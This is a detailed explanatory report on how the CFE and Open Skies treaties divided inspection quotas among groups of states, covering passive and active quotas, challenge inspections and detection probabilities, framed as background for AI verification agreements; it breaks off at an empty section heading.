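# Inspection quotas shared between groups of states: the CFE and Open Skies treaties and their use for AI verification

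## Why about thirty states agreed to inspect one another

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 gave its members the right to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory. Each came to cover thirty or more states. Neither had a standing international body to carry out inspections, so officials of one member state visited, or flew over, another. The treaties fixed how many visits or flights each state had to accept in a given period, and the members divided the right to make them. Much of this system has since collapsed. Russia suspended its part in CFE in 2007 and left in 2023. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in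 2021. The method is of interest again for agreements on artificial intelligence because a treaty among many states, unlike one between two powers, needs a rule for who inspects whom.

In the 1980s NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across a divided Germany. The official American history of CFE inspections (Harahan and Kuhn 1996, *The Treaty and the Mission* and the chapters that follow it) puts NATO's forces in Europe in 1986 at 3.67 million and the Pact's at 5.34 million. The gap in equipment worried Western planners more. In November 1990 the Pact states declared 33,191 tanks, 20,694 of them Soviet (Harahan and Kuhn 1996), and by then the Soviet Union had already moved thousands more east of the Urals. An earlier negotiation, which began in 1973 and dealt largely with troop numbers, had run for 17 years without result. The alliances could not agree whether to cut equally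 or down to equal levels, and the United States saw no satisfactory way to verify cuts in personnel. The deadlock eased in 1986–87, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev conceded that the side with more forces should make the larger cuts, provided that on-site inspection verified them.

CFE turned that concession into numerical limits. Its preamble, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), lists eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action as a priority. Each side could keep up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These five kinds of weapon are known as treaty-limited equipment. Based on the declared figures, the Pact states therefore had to give up about 13,000 tanks. The states parties eventually destroyed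 more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FPRI. The number of states parties had meanwhile grown to 30, because eight successor states replaced the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia split in two.

Open Skies is meant to let every member, including those without satellites, see what the others have on the ground, and so to help monitor other agreements and give warning in a crisis. It does not limit weapons. It covers a larger area than CFE because its flights may cross the members' whole territory, including Siberia and North America. FPRI describes the two treaties and the Vienna Document, a set of lesser military confidence-building rules, as one interlocking web.

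### Two states, an inspectorate, or everyone

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the standard case of two states checking each other. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, as the On-Site Inspection Agency's *A New Era in Arms Control* explains. The United States set up the agency in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and to escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. The cover of Harahan (1993), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows the simple routine that resulted, with an American and a Soviet team chief signing the same report in May 1991 after the last of 654 SS-20 missiles was destroyed. Yet even this treaty involved more than two states. Many of the missiles were in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that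 those countries had to consent before anyone could inspect on their soil.

An inspectorate can cover many states far more easily than the states can by inspecting one another, because each new member adds one host for it to visit and the other members need no arrangement with that member. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025, according to IAEA (2025). IAEA figures show that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days on such work in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. However,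 an inspectorate cannot guarantee access. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and by June it had managed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, according to IAEA (2026), a report to its board.

The third form is reciprocal inspection: officials of one state party inspect another under rules that bind both. CFE extended it from two states to many. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so thirty states make 435. Since either member of a pair may inspect the other, there are 870 possible inspector-to-host relations, and a thirty-first state would add sixty. A separate bargain for each pair would mean hundreds of negotiations, and each would affect the rest, because a host that had promised ten visits to one state would be less willing to accept visits from another. The governments also could not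 leave the inspecting to the two superpowers. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the full range of satellites and other technical means, and Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, thought the multilateral inspection measures especially necessary for that reason.

The states agreed on two quotas for each state instead of bargaining over each pair. A state's passive quota is the number of inspections or flights it must accept in a given period, and its active quota is the number it may carry out. The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* defines both. It ties the main passive quota to the number of military units and storage sites a state declares, so a large army receives more inspections than a small one.

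Three imaginary states show how the two quotas fit together. Suppose that A, the largest, must accept six inspections a year, B four and C two. Twelve inspections are then available, and the three might divide them like this:

| Host | Inspected by A | Inspected by B | Inspected by C | Passive quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| **Active quota** | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

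The right-hand column matters most to a host, and a common formula can settle it for every state at once. The cells in the middle can change from year to year. If C cannot afford its second trip to A, it can pass the visit to B. B's active quota then rises to six and C's falls to two, while A still receives six inspections. Someone still has to fill in the cells, and with thirty states there are 870 of them, most of which will be zero in any year. The quotas separate that problem from how much inspection each state must accept, which is harder for a general staff to concede.

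### The Stockholm precedent

A crude passive quota already existed in Europe. In September 1986 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included neutral countries as well as members of both alliances, agreed on rules for announcing large military exercises. OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) requires 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubts another's compliance may ask to inspect, giving its reasons, and the other state must agree. A dispute over whether the reasons are valid may not prevent or delay the inspection. The reply is due within 24 hours, and a team of up to four inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors have 48 hours in the area their state has named, and their government then sends its report to all the participating states.

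The host could still keep inspectors out of certain military installations and other sensitive points, but the duty to accept inspections was a large step. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986) reported that Moscow had for the first time accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Oleg Grinevsky, who negotiated for the Soviet Union at Stockholm and later in the CFE talks, said in a 1994 interview, *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, that he had suggested accepting one or two inspections a year. He argued that so few would convince the West of Soviet good intentions without harming the armed forces. Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the military, objected fiercely in the Politburo, and Gorbachev brought the two sides together. Grinevsky was defending his own work, but his argument helps explain the limits in the final text.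 No state had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state, which made losing the right to refuse tolerable.

The limit of three inspections a year also left a loophole. The document did not specify which of the thirty-four states should get the three places, and a visit from an ally used up a place just as a visit from an adversary did. A state with something to hide could in principle have invited its allies early in the year. In a statement annexed to the document, the participating states undertook not to use their alliances to get round the purposes of the inspection system, and they specifically mentioned the limit of three. Like the rest of the document, this undertaking was only politically binding. CFE, a legally binding treaty, dealt with the same danger by restricting inspections between allies and by sharing out active quotas in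 advance.

Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator of CFE, told the same historians that Stockholm mattered to the Europeans as much as INF did, because all 23 states negotiating CFE had taken part in Stockholm and only two had taken part in INF. The French in particular resented the use of INF as a model and worked to keep its terminology out of the talks, though American negotiators kept borrowing its procedures. CFE adopted only part of the Stockholm rule, however. Harahan and Kuhn explain that a state could not refuse an inspection of a site it had declared, but could refuse a challenge inspection, meaning one of an area it had not declared. If it refused, it had to offer assurances that no treaty-limited equipment was there.

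### Why inspection stayed in national hands

The governments in the CFE talks were familiar with the idea of an international inspectorate, since some of them were helping to design one for chemical weapons. In April 1989, a month after the talks opened in Vienna, the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a National Trial Inspection* described a rehearsal at a chemical plant to test whether the draft chemical weapons convention gave its planned "International Inspectorate" criteria that worked in practice. For tanks and artillery, the governments chose not to create an inspectorate. Under the CFE Protocol, inspectors are nationals of the states parties, and each team answers to the state that sends it.

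Koulik and Kokoski recount that in December 1989 the American Secretary of State, James Baker, proposed a NATO Arms Control Verification Staff. It would have coordinated inspections and helped individual allies, while verification remained formally a national responsibility. Several members rejected it, mainly because they feared that American views would dominate, as the United States had more experience of verifying arms treaties than any other ally. NATO settled for a coordinating committee, and a directorate that could review information but could not decide whether anyone had broken the treaty.

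Baker's proposed staff would have served only the sixteen allies, but its defeat suggests that an inspectorate for both sides would also have had poor prospects. Governments unwilling to work through a joint staff influenced by their closest ally were unlikely to welcome one in which the Soviet Union also had a say. The defeat does not show that anyone proposed such an inspectorate, or which governments would have rejected it.

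Their suspicion had some basis, because in October 1990, weeks before the signing, Hansen and his Soviet counterpart wrote the last parts of the inspection protocol alone in a room at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. The two then had to persuade their allies to accept the text. According to Harahan and Kuhn, many of the other signatories already believed that the superpowers were settling too much between themselves, and the European delegations began to meet separately.

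Under national inspection, a state that wanted to use its active quota needed trained inspectors, and every state needed escorts for foreign inspectors. According to Koulik and Kokoski, Britain planned a unit of 270 people and France one of 140, while Germany started with 100 and expected to reach 390. Smaller members had to find people with the same skills in much smaller forces.

### "Groups of States Parties"

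The CFE treaty set equal ceilings for two alliances, though neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact is a party to it. The states negotiated as members of alliances, but each was sovereign and would hold the treaty's rights and duties in its own name. French negotiators therefore argued against identifying the alliances in the text and persuaded the others to write "group of States Parties" instead. Harahan and Kuhn take this account from a 1993 study by the political scientist P. Terrence Hopmann. It fits France's position at the time, since France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and disliked any arrangement that treated Europe as two blocs.

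The Foreign and Commonwealth Office text defines one group as the states that signed the Treaty of Warsaw of 1955, and the other as those that signed or joined the Treaty of Brussels of 1948 or the Treaty of Washington of 1949. The article then lists each group's members by name. Because membership depends on having signed or joined one of these treaties in the past, a state could leave its alliance and still belong to its group.

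In June 1990, five months before the CFE treaty was ready, the Hungarian parliament voted 232 to 0 to open negotiations on leaving the Warsaw Pact. East Germany united with West Germany in October, reducing the number of negotiating states from 23 to 22. Most of the remaining Eastern European governments expected the Pact to dissolve by the end of 1991 and increasingly took their own positions in the talks. But they kept the group wording because Soviet troops were still withdrawing from Eastern Europe and, as Harahan and Kuhn explain, no government there wanted to put that withdrawal at risk by reopening the treaty's framework.

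So the groups outlasted the politics that had produced them. The Protocol limits inspections between members of the same group, but otherwise makes it "the responsibility solely of each group of States Parties" to allocate inspections among its members, so Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia would have to agree with Moscow on who inspected whom.

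## The CFE Treaty: how inspections were counted, limited and divided

Under the CFE Treaty, each state gave the others a detailed list of its forces, and the others inspected a sample of the places on the list. An inspector could tell whether a regiment had the number of tanks its government had declared, but not whether the Eastern group as a whole held 20,000 tanks or 25,000. Anyone could add up the declared figures and compare the group's total with its ceiling.

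### The ceilings and the yearly list

The treaty took effect provisionally on 17 July 1992, according to Harahan and Kuhn, and its ceilings became binding 40 months later, in November 1995. Within the ceilings for tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text also limits how many each group could keep in active units:

| Treaty-limited equipment | Ceiling for each group | Of which in active units |
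|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit |

Tanks, armoured vehicles and guns outside active units had to stay in designated storage sites, which Koulik and Kokoski describe as fenced compounds with no more than three gates and no firing ranges. Lower ceilings applied in smaller zones towards the middle of the continent. In the innermost zone, which covered Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each group could keep only 7,500 tanks in active units. The zones were meant to stop either alliance from massing weapons near the dividing line, which would have shortened the warning of an attack. Each group divided its ceilings among its members, and each member notified the others of its own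 maximum.

The states also had to agree on which weapons to count. They defined a tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and they counted artillery from a calibre of 100 millimetres upwards. The ceilings did not cover weapons that were still being manufactured, used only for research, kept in historical collections or awaiting export, so an inspector who found an unexpected tank had not necessarily found a violation. The ceilings also excluded many of the internal security forces' armoured vehicles.

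States exchanged their lists on signature, 30 days after entry into force, every 15 December, and once more at the end of the reductions. Each state described the structure of its land, air and air defence forces and gave the location, number and type of their weapons. It also named its declared sites and, for each one, an airport where inspectors could arrive and reach the site within the time allowed, normally nine hours. The quotas were percentages of what a state had listed, so its list determined how many inspections it would receive.

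### What counted as one object

The Protocol on Inspection uses "objects of verification" as its unit of counting. A brigade, regiment, air wing, independent battalion or battalion based apart from its brigade is one object if it holds treaty-limited equipment. Storage sites, independent repair units, training establishments and military airfields also count if such equipment is permanently or routinely there. However, an airfield qualifies only if at least six combat aircraft or helicopters regularly fly from it, and a training establishment only if a unit there uses at least 30 treaty-limited items, or more than 12 of one kind.

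A declared site can contain several objects, such as regiments. A team inspecting one object may look over the whole site, except for areas that belong exclusively to another object. The team needs a second inspection from the quota to see those areas.

The definition left gaps and gave states some choice. The American government's commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, notes that tanks in naval infantry units counted towards the ceilings but the units themselves were not objects, so inspectors could visit them only through a challenge inspection. A state could also treat battalions within 15 kilometres of one another, or of their brigade headquarters, as part of the brigade. Two states with identical forces might therefore declare different numbers of objects, and the one that merged its battalions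 would receive fewer inspections.

One of the main verification disputes in the negotiations was whether to base quotas on the number of objects. NATO wanted each state's quota to depend on its area and the number of weapons there. Koulik and Kokoski cite independent estimates that this would have produced about 350 inspections a year in the West and 800 in the East. The Warsaw Pact preferred to count units, storage sites and training camps. NATO objected that this would distort the quotas, because some states had many sites with small arsenals and others had a few sites with large ones.

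The treaty adopted the Eastern method, and NATO obtained higher percentages. Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, maintained that inspecting 7 or 8 per cent of the objects would be reliable enough, but to meet NATO's concerns he offered 15 per cent for the initial check and 10 per cent for each later year. The final text sets these figures at 20 and 15 per cent.

By February 1991 the NATO states had declared 1,899 objects and the Eastern states 1,507. Under the 20 per cent quota, NATO had to accept about 380 inspections in the first phase and the Eastern group 301, although the Eastern states had far more equipment to give up. The Soviet Union alone declared 910 objects and Germany 470, while Luxembourg declared two and Iceland none.

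### How many inspections a state had to accept

The passive quota changed with the phase of the treaty. In the first 120 days after entry into force, a state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its objects. The rate fell to 10 per cent a year during the three years of reductions, returned to 20 per cent for a second 120-day check, and was then 15 per cent a year for as long as the treaty lasted.

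The two short phases had the highest rates because inspectors had a new set of figures to check in each. In the first, they checked declared holdings before states had destroyed much, and in the second, they checked whether states had got down to their limits. The low rate in between did not mean less work for inspectors, because states could also watch weapons being destroyed, with no quota and no right for the host to refuse. In the three reduction years, American teams inspected 42 declared sites but made 137 visits to reduction sites, according to figures in Harahan and Kuhn.

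Until the end of the second check, challenge inspections were capped at 15 per cent of the declared-site inspections due on a state's territory. The cap then rose to 23 per cent. Each challenge inspection also counted towards the main quota for declared sites, so that quota limited the total of both kinds. If no state requested a challenge inspection, or the host refused one, the inspecting states could use that place in the quota for a declared site.

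For a state with 200 objects, all on its own soil and with no foreign forces there, the rules give the following numbers:

| Phase | Rate | Inspections to accept | Of which challenge inspections, at most | From one inspecting state, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Each of three reduction years | 10% | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Second 120-day check | 20% | 40 | 6 | 20 |
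| Each later year | 15% | 30 | 6 | 15 |

In the last row, 23 per cent of 30 is 6.9. The Protocol has no rule for fractions, but the American analysis argues for rounding down, because the text obliges a state to receive a number of inspections "not to exceed" its quota. The right-hand column applies a 50 per cent cap to each phase, but the treaty sets that cap per calendar year, and the phases do not match calendar years. According to the American analysis, the Joint Consultative Group, the committee of all the states parties, might have to resolve the mismatch.

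If the state keeps all 200 objects, it receives 140 inspections over the first three years and eight months. It receives an average of one every three days in the two short phases and one every twelve days in the permanent phase. The limit on simultaneous inspections is two teams or 2 per cent of the inspections due in the phase, whichever is greater, so the state never has to host more than two teams at a time. The percentage raised the limit above two only for the largest armies, and even the Soviet Union did not have to accept more than two teams in any one military district.

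Every state with objects had to accept at least one declared-site inspection a year, and every state with territory in the treaty's area had to accept at least one challenge inspection, subject to its right to refuse. Luxembourg's two objects would have produced a quota of 0.3 in the permanent phase, but because of this minimum it had to open one of them to inspection every year. Iceland had no objects of its own but could receive a challenge inspection. The United States and Canada had forces in Europe but no territory there, so they had no challenge quota.

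### How the groups divided the right to inspect

The rules for active quotas are much less detailed. Once a group had divided the inspections, each member had to tell all the other states its active quota, in most years by 15 January, a month after the data exchange. The Protocol contains no formula for the division, or even for the total that a group could divide. According to the American analysis, this was deliberate, because the negotiators could not agree on a formula and the United States in particular wanted to remain free to bargain inside the Western group.

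For the first phase, the Soviet Union notified 50 per cent of the Eastern group's total active quota, although it had about 60 per cent of the group's objects. NATO began with proportional shares, as Harahan and Kuhn describe. Each member's share of the inspections in the East would match its share of the inspections that NATO countries were liable to receive. The American share was 8 per cent, or about 20 of the 251 inspections that NATO planned for the first phase. After hard bargaining in the alliance's coordinating committee, the United States received 45.

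The Western states could not know how often the Eastern states would inspect one another, and each of those inspections would count against the same passive quotas. They therefore announced active quotas that together exceeded the number of inspections the Eastern states had to accept. Once a host had received all the inspections it owed, other states could not use any remaining rights to inspect it in that phase, so an active quota was closer to a statement of intent than to an entitlement. Koulik and Kokoski write that states could transfer parts of their active quotas to one another. The American analysis found no explicit rule on transfers, but it found nothing to stop a state from amending the number it had announced, so two states could make a transfer that way.

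Under one of the two caps on how a group could use its inspections, no state had to accept more than half of its passive quota in a calendar year from the same inspecting state. This chiefly restrained the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have used much of its active quota to inspect a single NATO country. The inspected state could waive this cap.

The second cap barred any state from inspecting another member of its own group more than five times a year. It was meant to close a loophole in the Stockholm rules, under which inspections by allies could use up a state's entire quota. On the 1991 figures, though, the cap closed the loophole only for large states. Each Eastern state had five fellow members, so it could receive up to 25 inspections a year from them. In a reduction year Czechoslovakia, with 185 objects, had to accept only 18 inspections and Hungary only five, so their allies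 could have used them all. The Soviet Union had to accept 91, which would have left at least 66 for NATO. For the smaller states the treaty relied on a general prohibition in Article XIV, which forbids states to use their inspection rights to "elude" the purposes of verification.

### Forces stationed abroad

In 1990 much of the equipment in Germany belonged to other countries. Under the Protocol's basic rule, an inspection counted against the state that owned the object, wherever the object was. A Soviet inspection of an American brigade in Bavaria used up part of the American quota and none of Germany's.

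On its own, this rule would have let the Soviet Union use all its inspections in Germany on American units. Another rule limited the share of inspections in a country that could be of a foreign state's units to that state's share of the objects there. The treaty also capped total inspections in each country at the phase's percentage of all objects there, including foreign ones.

The American analysis gives the example of a hypothetical Germany with 300 objects of its own and 200 that belong to four other states, 50 each. In the first 120 days, Germany's own quota is 60 inspections. All 500 objects count towards the limit on German territory, which is 100 inspections, and each of the four foreign states can receive at most a tenth of those, or ten. The limit on a state's territory could also be lower than its quota. If the Soviet Union had 500 objects, 400 of them at home, its quota would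 be 100 inspections, but it would have to accept only 80 on its own territory. States that wanted to use the other 20 would have to inspect Soviet units elsewhere.

Challenge inspections, by contrast, counted against the state whose territory the inspectors entered, whoever owned the buildings or equipment. In the German example, Germany could have to accept up to 15 such inspections, and each would reduce its own quota of 60 even if the inspectors had gone to look at an American depot. Koulik and Kokoski report that, days before the signing, negotiators still expected challenge inspections to cover areas of up to 100 square kilometres. Areas that large could have included several countries' facilities and used up too much of Germany's quota. The final limit was 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart.

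A state that stationed forces abroad also controlled access to them. At a site where only its weapons were present, its own officers led the escort team. If Germany accepted a Soviet inspector whom the United States had rejected, that inspector could enter Germany but not an American site there.

### One inspection from notice to report

Suppose a Dutch team wants to inspect a Polish tank regiment. At least 36 hours before the team arrives, the Dutch government tells Poland which airport it will use, who is coming and what language they will speak, but does not name the regiment. Poland has three hours to acknowledge the message and must immediately send copies to all the other states parties. The inspectors' names must be on a list Poland has already seen. Each state may list up to 400 inspectors, and any other state can have a name removed.

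The team may have up to nine inspectors, some of whom may come from other states parties, and can split into three groups. Polish escorts meet the team at the airport and check its equipment. The Protocol allows cameras, binoculars, passive night-vision devices, tape measures and laptop computers, and anything else needs Poland's approval. Poland provides food, beds and transport inside the country, while the Netherlands pays for the journey there and back.

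The team names the site between one and sixteen hours after landing, at a time fixed in the original notice. Poland cannot refuse the visit and can delay it only for force majeure or because the limit on simultaneous teams has been reached. It normally has to get the team to the gate within nine hours, and may use up to six of those hours to prepare the site. The Polish general staff has known for a day and a half that inspectors were coming, and could tell roughly where from the airport they used, but it has had only a few hours to move any tanks from this regiment.

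At the site, the escorts give the team a diagram, and the team has half an hour to choose which object to inspect. The escorts then give a briefing of up to an hour, in which they must explain any difference between the number of weapons present and the last declared figure. For tanks, they must say where any missing ones are and where any extra ones came from. If the difference is larger than 15 per cent, the team may go to the place the escorts named and check the explanation.

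The limits on access are based on the size of the weapons. Inspectors may enter any building where treaty-limited equipment is permanently or routinely present. The escorts can keep them out of other buildings whose only entrances are personnel doors no more than two metres wide, and away from containers less than two metres in any dimension. Poland may cover individual items of sensitive equipment with shrouds and declare certain places "sensitive points". In each case the escorts must state whether any treaty-limited equipment is inside or underneath. If they say there is, they must satisfy the team that there is no more than they have declared. If they say there is none, the inspectors have no right to lift the cover, but they can record an unresolved doubt in their report.

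The team can stay at a declared site for up to 48 hours and may then go on to others. It may remain in the country for 48 hours for the first object it inspects and another 36 for each one after that, up to ten days in total. Before leaving a site, it writes a standardised report listing the number and type of weapons it saw. The Polish escorts can add comments and must countersign within an hour. Both governments keep a copy, and either may send it to other states parties. The Joint Consultative Group can usually see it too. The report does not include a judgement on compliance, so the Dutch government decides for itself whether the count shows a violation and whether to raise it with the others.

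A challenge inspection begins the same way, but the team draws the boundary of an area instead of naming a declared site. Poland then has two hours to accept or refuse. Under *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas* of the Protocol, a refusal must come with assurances and does not count against the inspecting state's quota, and the team can immediately name another area or a declared site. If Poland accepts, the inspectors have up to 24 hours in the area. According to the American analysis, other states could accuse a government of bad faith if it refused consistently.

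Challenge inspections were weakest against a state that was hiding something, since that state would have the most reason to use its right to refuse. Refusing would still draw attention to the area, and Harahan and Kuhn note that assurances would be hard to give if another state had photographs of tanks there. American teams made few challenge inspections. They made one in the first phase, compared with 43 declared-site inspections, and eight over the next three years, compared with 42.

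### What a sample of sites can detect

The quotas left most objects unvisited in any year, so their value depended on how likely inspectors were to visit one with a violation. In the permanent phase, a state with 100 objects would have to accept 15 inspections a year. This example assumes that the inspecting states choose 15 different objects at random and that a visit to a violating site always reveals the violation.

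If only one object has illegal tanks, inspectors have a 15 per cent chance of finding it in a year. If the state repeats the offence every year and the inspectors draw a new sample each time, their cumulative chance of catching it passes 50 per cent in the fifth year.

Suppose that ten of the 100 objects have illegal tanks. The inspectors miss them all only if all ten are among the 85 objects that nobody visits. The chance of this is 85/100 for the first, 84/99 for the second if the first was missed, and so on down to 76/91 for the tenth. The product of these ten fractions is about 0.18, so the inspectors have about an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

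Koulik and Kokoski use a simpler formula, in which each inspection has the same 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, whatever the earlier ones have covered. For 15 inspections it gives 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent. The formula allows the same object to be inspected twice, as could happen if several governments chose their sites without consulting one another. The gap between the two figures is small, and sharing the results makes a bigger difference. A government that makes three of the 15 inspections and learns nothing about the other 12 has only a 27 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten violations.

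A fixed percentage also gives less assurance about small states than about large ones. The table assumes the 15 per cent rate and perfect inspections:

| Objects | Inspections a year | Chance of detection if one object is in violation | Chance of detection if a tenth of the objects are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 28% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 82% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 97% |

The third column is the same for all three states because the risk to a single object depends only on the share of objects that inspectors visit. The fourth column rises with the size of the army because a tenth of a larger army's objects is a larger number, and each additional object used for cheating gives inspectors another chance to find it. A small state that cheats at a tenth of its objects is harder to catch, but it also gains fewer tanks.

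These figures fall quickly if inspections are imperfect. If a visit to a violating site has only an even chance of revealing the violation, because the extra tanks are under shrouds or away on exercise, the 82 per cent becomes about 55. Challenge inspections also reduce the number of visits to declared sites. For a state with 100 objects, up to three of the 15 inspections can be challenge inspections. If the inspecting states ask for all three, the 12 visits left for declared sites have a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten violating sites.

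Koulik and Kokoski nevertheless thought the sample large enough, because the violations that mattered would be large. They cite a view among Western experts that an excess had to reach 20 or 30 per cent of the limits to matter militarily. If a state concentrated even a 10 per cent excess at 1 per cent of its objects, each of those would have to hold roughly ten times its allowance, which Koulik and Kokoski expected satellites and other sources to reveal. If the state spread the excess over many objects instead, random inspection would almost certainly find it. The argument is convincing for equipment at declared sites. It does not cover tanks in a forest or a factory that the state has never listed, because no sample drawn from the list can include them. Other states could look for those only through the treaty's challenge inspections or with their own satellites and aircraft.

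A government with good intelligence could send its teams to sites where it already suspected a violation, instead of choosing sites at random. France planned to use its few inspections this way. Koulik and Kokoski recommended combining the two methods, because intelligence can be wrong and a random sample provides a check on it.

### What a new member adds

The passive quota does not depend on the number of states parties. The state with 200 objects must accept 30 inspections a year in the permanent phase whether it has 21 treaty partners or 29. If it had instead promised each partner two visits a year, growth from 22 members to 30 would have raised its burden from 42 inspections to 58. Under the quota system, a new member brings its own objects, which the others may inspect, and shares with them the 30 visits that the older member already owes. The quota also limits the host's practical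 work. Thirty inspections of at most 48 hours each put inspectors on site for no more than 60 days a year, and the general staff can plan for that without knowing who will come.

Some paperwork grows as more states join. A government with 29 partners, each allowed to list up to 400 inspectors, could have 11,600 names to check, compared with 8,400 when it had 21 partners. Dividing active quotas also becomes harder, because more governments want a share of the same visits and some have no other way to see inside a neighbour's bases.

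Because the number of inspections a state had to accept depended on how many objects it declared, governments had a reason to declare fewer. They could merge battalions on paper where the 15-kilometre rule allowed it, remove a unit's treaty-limited equipment so that it no longer counted, as happened to Soviet units whose weapons went east of the Urals before the signing, or disband the unit, which was closer to the treaty's purpose. A state that went from 200 objects to 160 would see its permanent quota fall from 30 inspections to 24 after the next December exchange, without negotiation.

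## The CFE Treaty after the Warsaw Pact: coordination in one group, mistrust in the other

The Warsaw Pact dissolved on 1 July 1991 and the Soviet Union on 25 December, before the first CFE inspectors set out in July 1992. The treaty's eastern group still existed, because membership did not depend on the alliance. Its governments had to divide weapons and inspections among themselves without an alliance to work through, while the western governments still had NATO.

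### From 22 states parties to 30

According to the *Chronology* in Harahan and Kuhn, eight of the fifteen states that succeeded the Soviet Union had former Soviet forces on their territory and lay within the treaty's area: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed out of the treaty. In October 1991 the Soviet government had declared that it would quickly withdraw its weapons from the three states, and the Joint Consultative Group stopped treating them as part of the area.

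In January 1992 the NATO members, the former Pact states and all the new states except Kazakhstan met in Brussels. They agreed that the successor states within the treaty's area should accept the Soviet obligations in full, so the successors had to divide a fixed total among themselves. They did so in Tashkent on 15 May. On 5 June, 29 states signed a document in Oslo that made all eight successors parties to the treaty. After Czechoslovakia split, the treaty had 30 parties, 16 in the western group and 14 in the eastern one.

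Each successor state's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, was a fixed percentage of the objects it declared. When a Soviet regiment in Ukraine became Ukrainian, it therefore counted towards Ukraine's quota, and the successors needed no bargain like the one in Tashkent to set their passive quotas.

Using the right to inspect was harder. Harahan and Kuhn's *Final Preparations* describes only Russia, Ukraine and Belarus as having professional inspectors and escorts. Russia had inherited the agency that the Soviet Union set up in 1987 for the INF Treaty, and Belarus and Ukraine had people who had worked under that treaty. The other five states had little or no experience of treaty inspections, and many of the new states were involved in wars.

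The Protocol on Inspection limited each member of a group to five inspections a year of any other member. This limit also became weaker when the eastern group grew from six members to 14, because the number of inspections a state could receive from its own side rose from 25 a year to 65. At the permanent rate of 15 per cent, a state would need about 440 objects before the limit guaranteed NATO one inspection. In 1991 the Soviet Union was the only eastern state with that many.

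### NATO's committee and its timetable

NATO created its Verification Coordinating Committee in 1990, during the CFE negotiations. Every ally had a seat, and the committee reported to the alliance's governing council, according to NATO's archived description. Its first large task was to divide among the allies the 251 inspections of eastern sites they planned for the treaty's first 120 days. The United States obtained 45 of them.

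The American delegates argued that the number of objects a country declared was a poor measure of its contribution to the alliance. The United States also had the experience, money and transport to carry out many inspections. The Europeans wanted a share because European security was their concern too. Harahan and Kuhn explain that some small allies had so few objects that they did not want to pay for their own inspection teams. These allies gave up inspections to the United States on condition that their inspectors could join the American teams.

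The committee's staff then gave each ally three-day slots in particular eastern countries, and the ally chose which site to visit. A 120-day period contains 40 such slots, so 251 visits would have kept about six NATO teams in the East at any time. Most hosts did not have to accept more than two teams at once, and without a timetable several allies might have arrived together and exceeded that limit. More allies wanted to inspect Russia than any other state. Assigning countries in advance gave each ally at least some opportunity to inspect the forces that mattered to it.

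The allies could interpret the treaty differently. A Canadian team arrived in Russia on 17 July 1992, the day the treaty took effect. The Americans thought the first step that day was to announce an inspection, so their team arrived on the 18th.

NATO's timetable made inspections more expensive. A team may spend 84 hours in a country if it inspects two objects, but a three-day slot lasts only 72. Harahan and Kuhn's *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations* records 22 American missions that inspected one site and 11 that inspected two. None lasted close to the ten days the treaty allows. Russian teams, which did not have to fit into NATO's slots, inspected ten American sites in two missions, so they paid for two journeys instead of five or six.

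The allies also shared their inspection results in a database called VERITY. It mattered most to governments with few inspections of their own, because they could learn of violations that other teams had found.

Allies could also see more sites by sending inspectors as guests on each other's teams, since an inspection used up a place only for the state that led it. Harahan and Kuhn's *Residual Level Validation Period* records that during the second 120-day check, from November 1995 to March 1996, the United States led 38 inspections and had guests on 56 teams led by other states. Americans therefore took part in at least 94 of NATO's 246 inspections while using only 38 places. The American-led teams took 65 foreign guests.

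### Eastern inspectors on western teams

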